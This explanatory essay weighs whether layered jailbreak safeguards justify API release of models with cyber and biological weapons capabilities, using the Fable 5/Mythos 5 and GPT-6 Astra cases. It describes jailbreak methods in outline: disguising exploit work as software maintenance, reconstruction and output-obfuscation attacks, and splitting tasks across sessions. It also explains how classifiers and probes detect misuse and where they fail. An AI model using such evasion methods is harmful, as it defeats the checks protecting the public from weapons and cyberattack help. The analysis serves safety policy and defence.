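# Can jailbreak safeguards justify releasing AI models with dangerous capabilities through an API?

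## What it means to release a dangerous model behind safeguards

Deploying an AI model through an API (application programming interface) means running it on the developer's or a cloud partner's servers, where customers' software can send it requests and get answers back. Users never hold the model itself. Chat websites and apps work the same way. Some of the models that companies now sell this way can help a user break into a computer network or work towards a biological or chemical weapon. The companies rely on safeguards, meaning any measures that stop users from getting dangerous help that a model is able to give. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether such safeguards can be strong enough to justify the release.

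Instead of offering a model through an API, a developer can publish its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot get the copies back, so the safeguards last only as long as each user chooses to keep them.

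### One model, two releases

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in an unusually clear example of release behind safeguards. Both have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to the general public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

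Anthropic (2026) reported in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on these tests because its safeguards detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. When the safeguards don't trigger, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly. The safeguards are therefore the only difference in cybersecurity between Fable 5, which is public, and Mythos 5, which is restricted, so a member of the public who fully bypassed them would in effect be using Mythos 5.

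Every request to Fable 5 passes through servers that Anthropic or a partner controls, so Anthropic can filter requests using classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a prompt or answer in Anthropic's apps, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice of the switch. A program that calls the API gets a refusal with a stated category, unless its developer has opted in to the same fallback.

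The company can also log requests and search them later for abuse, as far as its privacy promises to customers allow. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the new monitoring on that model leaves OpenAI's zero-data-retention commitments intact, so its logs are more complete for some customers than for others.

When a developer changes a model served through an API, the change reaches every user at once. By 11 June 2026, Anthropic had changed how Fable 5 responds to requests for help in building rival frontier models, without customers having to install anything. A developer can also switch a model off. Defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that Anthropic did this with both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with a US government directive.

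### Capability thresholds and current ratings

In cybersecurity, the main worry is models that find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and turn them into exploits. OpenAI plans its safeguards around scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. In biology and chemistry, the company considers both novices trying to produce a known pathogen and experts trying to produce a new one. Much of the same knowledge helps people patch software or develop vaccines, which is why an AI developer might want to sell it.

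Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' own safety policies. Each sets capability thresholds in advance and links them to protections the company must have in place. The table lists the thresholds most relevant to misuse, with Anthropic's ratings as of June 2026 and OpenAI's as of November 2026.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Rating |
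|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having this capability |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons of this kind | Anthropic judges Mythos 5 to fall short |
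| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention | No model so far |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

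OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to be rated Critical in any cyber assessment; OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with the same two misuse ratings and a new High rating for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

The biological ratings are judgement calls, as both companies acknowledge. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6 Astra rests largely on four sets of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, which the company considers one of the main bottlenecks for novices. The model scored about 56% on the virology set, where a strong expert scores about 31%, but 41% on published lab protocols, below the expert mark of 54%. On another set it scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI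 counted every refusal as a correct answer, which it does because safety training can hide what a model knows. Counting that adjusted score, the model was above the expert mark on three of the four sets, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to tell models apart. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four prediction tasks with preliminary cut-offs, and GPT-6 Astra passed none.

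Anthropic called its verdict on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, but likely to speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise its chances of success. So it put new biology classifiers on Fable 5 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. When a verdict is this uncertain, the threshold is better treated as a reason for caution than as a measurement.

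The evidence for the cyber rating is more direct. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator rights. In an outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result fits poorly with a threshold that concerns only hardened targets, though the two sets of tests used different targets.

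### The December test with safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published further evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

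GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, with no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

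Two conditions made the test easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with an alert security team would be harder to hack.

The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it stressed that the results do not reflect public use. But this condition is the informative one for judging safeguards, because it gives an idea of what a user could do if the public safeguards failed completely, at a price almost anyone could afford.

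### How the decision to release comes to rest on safeguards

Neither policy rules out releasing a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, then concluded that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leadership decided. The public version of the report omits details that could help attackers.

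If Anthropic believes that its protections keep the risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, since the answer then matters less to the overall assessment. This is a reasonable use of effort, but it means the case for release depends mostly on the safeguards. At both companies, the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough work for the developer that built them.

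### Jailbreaks and the layers against them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, so an attacker using it may get one forbidden answer and then be refused on the next question. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. At its most complete, it lets the attacker use the model as if it had no safeguards. Each tester chooses how wide the range must be, so two teams that both report "no universal jailbreak" may have looked for different things.

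The distinction matters because serious attacks take many steps. OpenAI is less concerned about one biological answer getting past one layer of defence because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed. In its cyber work, it prioritises jailbreaks that people can reuse widely, but it also tracks task-specific failures if a single one would enable an important step towards severe harm. A user can also split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products, which hardly counts as a jailbreak.

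Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI describe these layers of protection:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests, including ones in disguise.
- Classifiers check what goes into or comes out of the model and block what looks dangerous.
- Stricter settings make the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the developer considers higher risk.
- Vetted access reserves the most dangerous capabilities for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
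- Offline detection looks for misuse after the fact, so that the developer can ban the accounts behind it.
- Bug bounties pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and report them.
- Rapid response closes a jailbreak after someone has found it.
- Security controls on the weights make it harder to steal the model and run it without any of the other layers.

No single layer has to be perfect. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other layers have to handle the requests the model doesn't refuse. This only works if the layers don't all fail on the same prompts, so OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers.

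A layer of safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested several versions of that model with different safeguards turned on. An early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading screening, the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. Every version with full production safeguards refused them, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the gap. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

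### The question that remains

All of these layers except the last work only against attackers who use the API. A thief with a copy of the weights would face no classifiers, logging or bans. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were prioritising this, and it rated the risk no higher than for other models on the market. The argument over jailbreaks is therefore weakest against the attackers with the most resources, who may be able to steal the weights.

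Even if the weights are secure, safeguards can't protect a model perfectly. Anthropic describes breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Testers can express that difficulty as the hours or money a break takes. It also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's biological threat models range from lone individuals to state programmes, and a barrier that stops the former may only delay the latter. The difficulty also changes over time, as attackers learn and developers fix weaknesses. The case for release therefore depends on how much jailbreak resistance, against which attackers and for how long, would make release acceptable.

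## The case for releasing behind layered safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a model can be safe enough to release even if its safeguards sometimes fail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It compared jailbreaks to the flaws in all software, but noted that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible too. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

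OpenAI makes a similar argument for GPT-6 Astra. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find one. In biology, it relies on refusals, blocked answers and bans to create "meaningful friction" for people who keep probing the model for dangerous help.

Both companies judge their safeguards by how hard they are to break, but they have recently concentrated on different layers. Anthropic gives classifiers a particularly important role, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI had already added new classifiers for GPT-5.6, so for GPT-6 Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals.

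### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a member of the public asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit, but words the request to look like something else. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, so its published research gives a fair idea of what happens:

1. Anthropic has already trained the model to decline such requests. OpenAI does the same and measures this layer on its own: on severe biological prompts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
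2. A classifier reads the prompt and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request.
3. If the prompt gets through, the model starts to answer. It may still refuse because of its training.
4. A classifier keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway.
5. If a classifier blocks the prompt or the answer, a weaker model answers instead.
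6. Anthropic can later search for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, including traffic from business customers.

Cutting off an answer is hard because users see the text while the model is still producing it. The classifier has to judge an unfinished answer, and the software has to act on the result immediately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early test in which a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. OpenAI's system can pause an answer instead. When it detects signs in GPT-6 Astra's internal activity that harmful content may be coming, it stops sending text to the user while a separate check looks at the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

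The fallback to a weaker model makes broad blocking less disruptive, since people whose harmless questions trigger a classifier still get an answer. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it.

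Anthropic makes this judgement separately for each field. By August 2026, Fable 5 was passing blocked biology requests to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which the company considers less capable than Fable 5 in biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 passes risky cyber requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology questions itself. An attacker who triggers a classifier can therefore still use a capable model, but gains little beyond what models already on sale could provide.

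Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for a dangerous request to get through. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. Only 0.1% get past all three if the misses are independent, but 10% do if every layer misses the same requests.

Attackers can also keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the safeguards, so a low average miss rate doesn't guarantee safety. Extra layers help against a persistent attacker mainly by making this search longer, which also gives the developer more failed attempts to notice.

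### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's classifiers start from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for which content is harmful and which is harmless. In the example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the full constitution for chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the harmful ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless categories stop the classifier from learning to block everything that mentions chemistry.

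Sharma and colleagues trained models specially to apply the rules, rather than asking a general-purpose model to do it. This makes the filter cheaper to run and lets researchers fix weaknesses as they find them. To get enough training examples, they used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It wrote requests in every category of the constitution, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

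The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also described known jailbreak techniques to a helpful-only model and had it invent new attacks, some of which ran over several turns of conversation. Finally, they added a large pool of harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives.

The first generation used two classifiers trained on this data. The input classifier checked the whole prompt for harmful requests. It also learned to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier received only the answer and could not have decoded a reply written in that code.

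The output classifier had to forecast, at each token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens with the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimised

$$\lambda \, L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p_k\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate, after seeing the first $k$ tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful. The penalty $L_{\text{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) grows as a forecast moves away from the true label, and is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. The term $L_{\text{text}}$ keeps the classifier practising ordinary text prediction, which stabilises the training, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so Sharma and colleagues also tried using the highest probability reached so far as the forecast, and found that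 this improved performance.

In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. People who change their approach after each failure are harder to block, and Anthropic recommended using other defences alongside the classifiers.

This method lets developers change what the classifier blocks by editing its rules, called a constitution, and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks, so retraining alone may be too slow to deal with a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

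### What the second generation changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) identified two kinds of attack that could get past the first generation of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the prompt. Both exploited the fact that one classifier read only prompts and the other only answers.

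The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then judges each new part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless on its own, but not next to a prompt that uses "food flavourings" as code for chemical ingredients. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the older design. The change needed no new training technique, because Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers, but it made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run.

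To save compute, the researchers first screen every exchange with a lighter classifier, which sends suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Since a flag at the first stage doesn't block anything, the lighter classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

Anthropic then found a first stage that needs even less compute, a linear probe. As a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. A probe calculates a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to evade, because attackers can influence a model's final output more easily than its activations.

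Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raised a problem. Two answers can have the same harmless opening and then diverge, with only one becoming harmful. If the training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token $t$ a weight of

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

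where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless count for very little, so it can rate a harmless opening as harmless without being penalised for what comes later. Confident false alarms count for a lot. The averaging also stops a single odd token from blocking an answer.

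In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In a one-month trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

The two parts also make somewhat different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The Swiss cheese argument depends on this kind of independence. But the attacks were a fixed set, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool the probe. The researchers later had people attack the combined system directly, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700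 hours.

OpenAI has a similar design, with classifiers that read activations and are trained separately for each model because the patterns differ. But its first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity at all, whereas Anthropic's looks for harmful exchanges. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the answer by type of threat, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high.

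### Where the classifiers draw the line

However good a classifier is, its developer has to decide what it should block. This is difficult in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all requests |
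| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
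| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Some prohibited uses also have value for defenders. For example, security teams regularly practise hiding from detection software. Anthropic prohibits such uses because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders, or because the potential harm is so great. For high-risk dual-use requests, it often can't tell an authorised security test from a real attack by the request alone, because the difference is who is asking and whether they have permission.

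Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that widely available models could also find, because this helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to block Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. But when a user asks Fable 5 to check some code, a classifier can't know in advance which kind of flaw is there. The dividing line between the two kinds also changes as other companies' models improve.

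Anthropic deals with some of this uncertainty by setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This safety margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign requests. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate some users.

The margin also affects how much a jailbreak achieves. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer the classifier would normally block, but the request still falls within the margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones go beyond the margin and produce dangerous behaviour. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

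A wide margin works best against requests that look only slightly safer than they are. It offers less protection against dangerous requests disguised as routine debugging, because the classifier rates them safe enough to fall outside the margin. Reading the full exchange and the model's activations may help catch these requests.

Developers can change the margin over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In its August update, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin but still blocked dual-use research such as virology. In cybersecurity, Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

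OpenAI varies its limits by account. Its standard policy for GPT-6 Astra typically allows many dual-use cyber requests, but its monitors block riskier ones, such as large-scale automated searches for flaws, for users outside its vetted access programme. For higher-risk accounts, stricter settings make the model refuse most dual-use requests as well. This burdens ordinary users less than strict limits for everyone would, but the stricter settings can only help once OpenAI has recognised a dangerous user.

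### The premises behind the argument

The case for release can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Wide access to the model has benefits that people would lose, or get later, if the developer withheld it.
2. The safeguards stop people who ask for dangerous help without trying to evade them.
3. Jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous help are costly to find.
4. Most of the jailbreaks that people do find give an attacker little.
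5. The developer catches misuse quickly, before it causes severe harm.
6. The remaining risk is therefore small enough to justify release.

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, so users in those sessions got the model's full performance.

There is also direct evidence that the safeguards stop undisguised requests. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks. Under its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. But Anthropic's tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so they don't measure how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks. That part of the argument depends on the other three premises.

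The companies' claim that jailbreaks take "considerable time and effort" to find is hard to test because they don't quantify it. That difficulty also protects the public only while the method stays secret, since one person may need weeks to find a jailbreak that everyone else can use easily once it's public. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by giving public techniques the highest score for discoverability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which should make old methods harder to reuse.

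How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on the kind of attack. A narrow jailbreak is of little use to a non-expert who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon and who, as Sharma and colleagues point out, can't check the model's answers. A single answer can matter much more in cybersecurity. Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable.

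Developers also have more time to catch some kinds of misuse than others. A weapons project that needs help over many sessions gives the developer many chances to notice it. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to break into the AI Security Institute's test network, so a review days later would be too late to prevent a similar attack.

These three premises can partly make up for one another. If jailbreaks are easy to find, for example, fast detection could still limit the damage. But a skilled, well-funded attacker could weaken all three at once. Such a person can search longer for a jailbreak and make better use of the answers. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research, which would make their misuse harder to catch.

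## The case for withdrawing a model once a jailbreak is shown

In June 2026, the US government took the view that a developer that learns of a jailbreak must fix it or withdraw the model, which is much stricter than the view Anthropic and OpenAI take. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and three days after the model's release the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

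David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who now helps lead President Trump's panel of science advisers, defended the decision on X on 13 June. The blog post *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) reproduces the main passage. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," Sacks wrote, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber capabilities get them. He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for it to be regulated, so the company was responsible for patching any vulnerability in the guardrails, "big or small". Sacks rejected the claim that this jailbreak was minor, saying that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

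The argument is persuasive because Anthropic accepts its premise. The company limits Mythos 5 to vetted partners because the model's cyber skills would attract malicious users, so it can't consistently be indifferent to a jailbreak that gives the public those skills.

A defender of the government could add that nobody knows how much a jailbreak unlocks when it is first discovered, and that the company assessing it loses money if it turns out to be serious. The developer can also switch the model back on after a pause, but it can't take back a working exploit from an attacker.

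### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it had told the government about the planned date several times and met no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so a shutdown appeared to be against Amazon's interests.

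The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Axios they had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw it. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it.

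Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei must have known something about the jailbreak, since he argued in calls with officials that it was narrow. But Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and 90 minutes is far too short to retrain a classifier. If the source described the deadline correctly, Anthropic could meet it only by withdrawing the models.

The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial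 AI model already in wide public use.

Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which may have given the government another reason to act. Proof would have made the case much stronger, because the government would have been responding to actual misuse by a capable adversary. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic says they never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

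On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their non-American staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government was confident in the protections for these trusted users. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and returned worldwide on 1 July. This sequence is consistent with Sacks's argument, since vetted users got the restricted model back first and the public had to wait for better safeguards.

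### What the technique produced

The Amazon researchers used a simple disguise, presenting security work as ordinary software maintenance. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused an open request for a security review but helped with the disguised one. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

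Anthropic reports that Fable 5 found a number of flaws this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company then tried less capable models, and several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only abilities within the safety margin, none of them unique to Mythos.

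Moussouris reached a similar view. She regards finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes as defenders' everyday work, and she doesn't count the model's help with it as a bypass. She also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter describes Mythos-class models as good at finding flaws and building exploits, but "not uniquely good". If that is right, it undermines both the government's order and Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos 5, which is that the model does this work more effectively than any other.

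The number of signatures on the letter overstates the outside support for Anthropic's account. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, and she noted that the other signatories hadn't seen it. The letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals think of AI models in general, but not of what Amazon found. Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself, although anyone with the report could repeat it.

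During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This doesn't quite refute Moussouris, because Anthropic closed the gap by blocking more requests, and it acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging work more often. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris still objected that "trigger-happy guardrails" get in defenders' way. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle the next one.

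The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government test, and it gives no success rates or hours of effort, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. It still complicates the government's case, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, and its testers apparently thought highly of the same safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed.

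### Would the standard halt all releases?

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind, so applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

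One official answered this by telling Axios that other models on the market posed no such threat because none surpassed Mythos's level of capability. Any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. The strict standard would then apply only to the most capable models, and companies could keep selling the rest.

This limits the damage for a while, but more models reach any fixed level as the technology improves. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. The halt that Anthropic warned of hasn't happened, but Anthropic may have read the standard correctly, and the government may have stopped applying it so strictly.

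Sacks also demanded less than a ban on models with jailbreaks. He said the administration wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. On this account, the government was punishing a poor response to a warning, and a developer that responds well is less likely to face a similar order.

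Under a fix-or-withdraw rule, a model's availability depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how long repairs take. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If each repair took two weeks, the model had to stay offline during repairs, and someone reported a new jailbreak once a month, the model would be unavailable about half the time. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks, so reports could come more often. A developer could keep a useful service running under this rule only if it could leave the model up while repairing less serious jailbreaks, which would require an agreed way to tell which ones are serious.

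### Which jailbreaks defeat the case for release

Sacks claims that the guardrails failed and concludes that Mythos is exposed. That conclusion is nearly correct if the jailbreak is universal, because little would separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

A narrow jailbreak exposes only the answers it unlocks. Let $M$ be the harmful tasks that the restricted model can do, $W$ the harmful tasks that widely available models can already do, and $J$ the tasks that a jailbreak unlocks. The jailbreak gives the public a new dangerous capability only if

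$$J \cap (M \setminus W) \neq \varnothing$$

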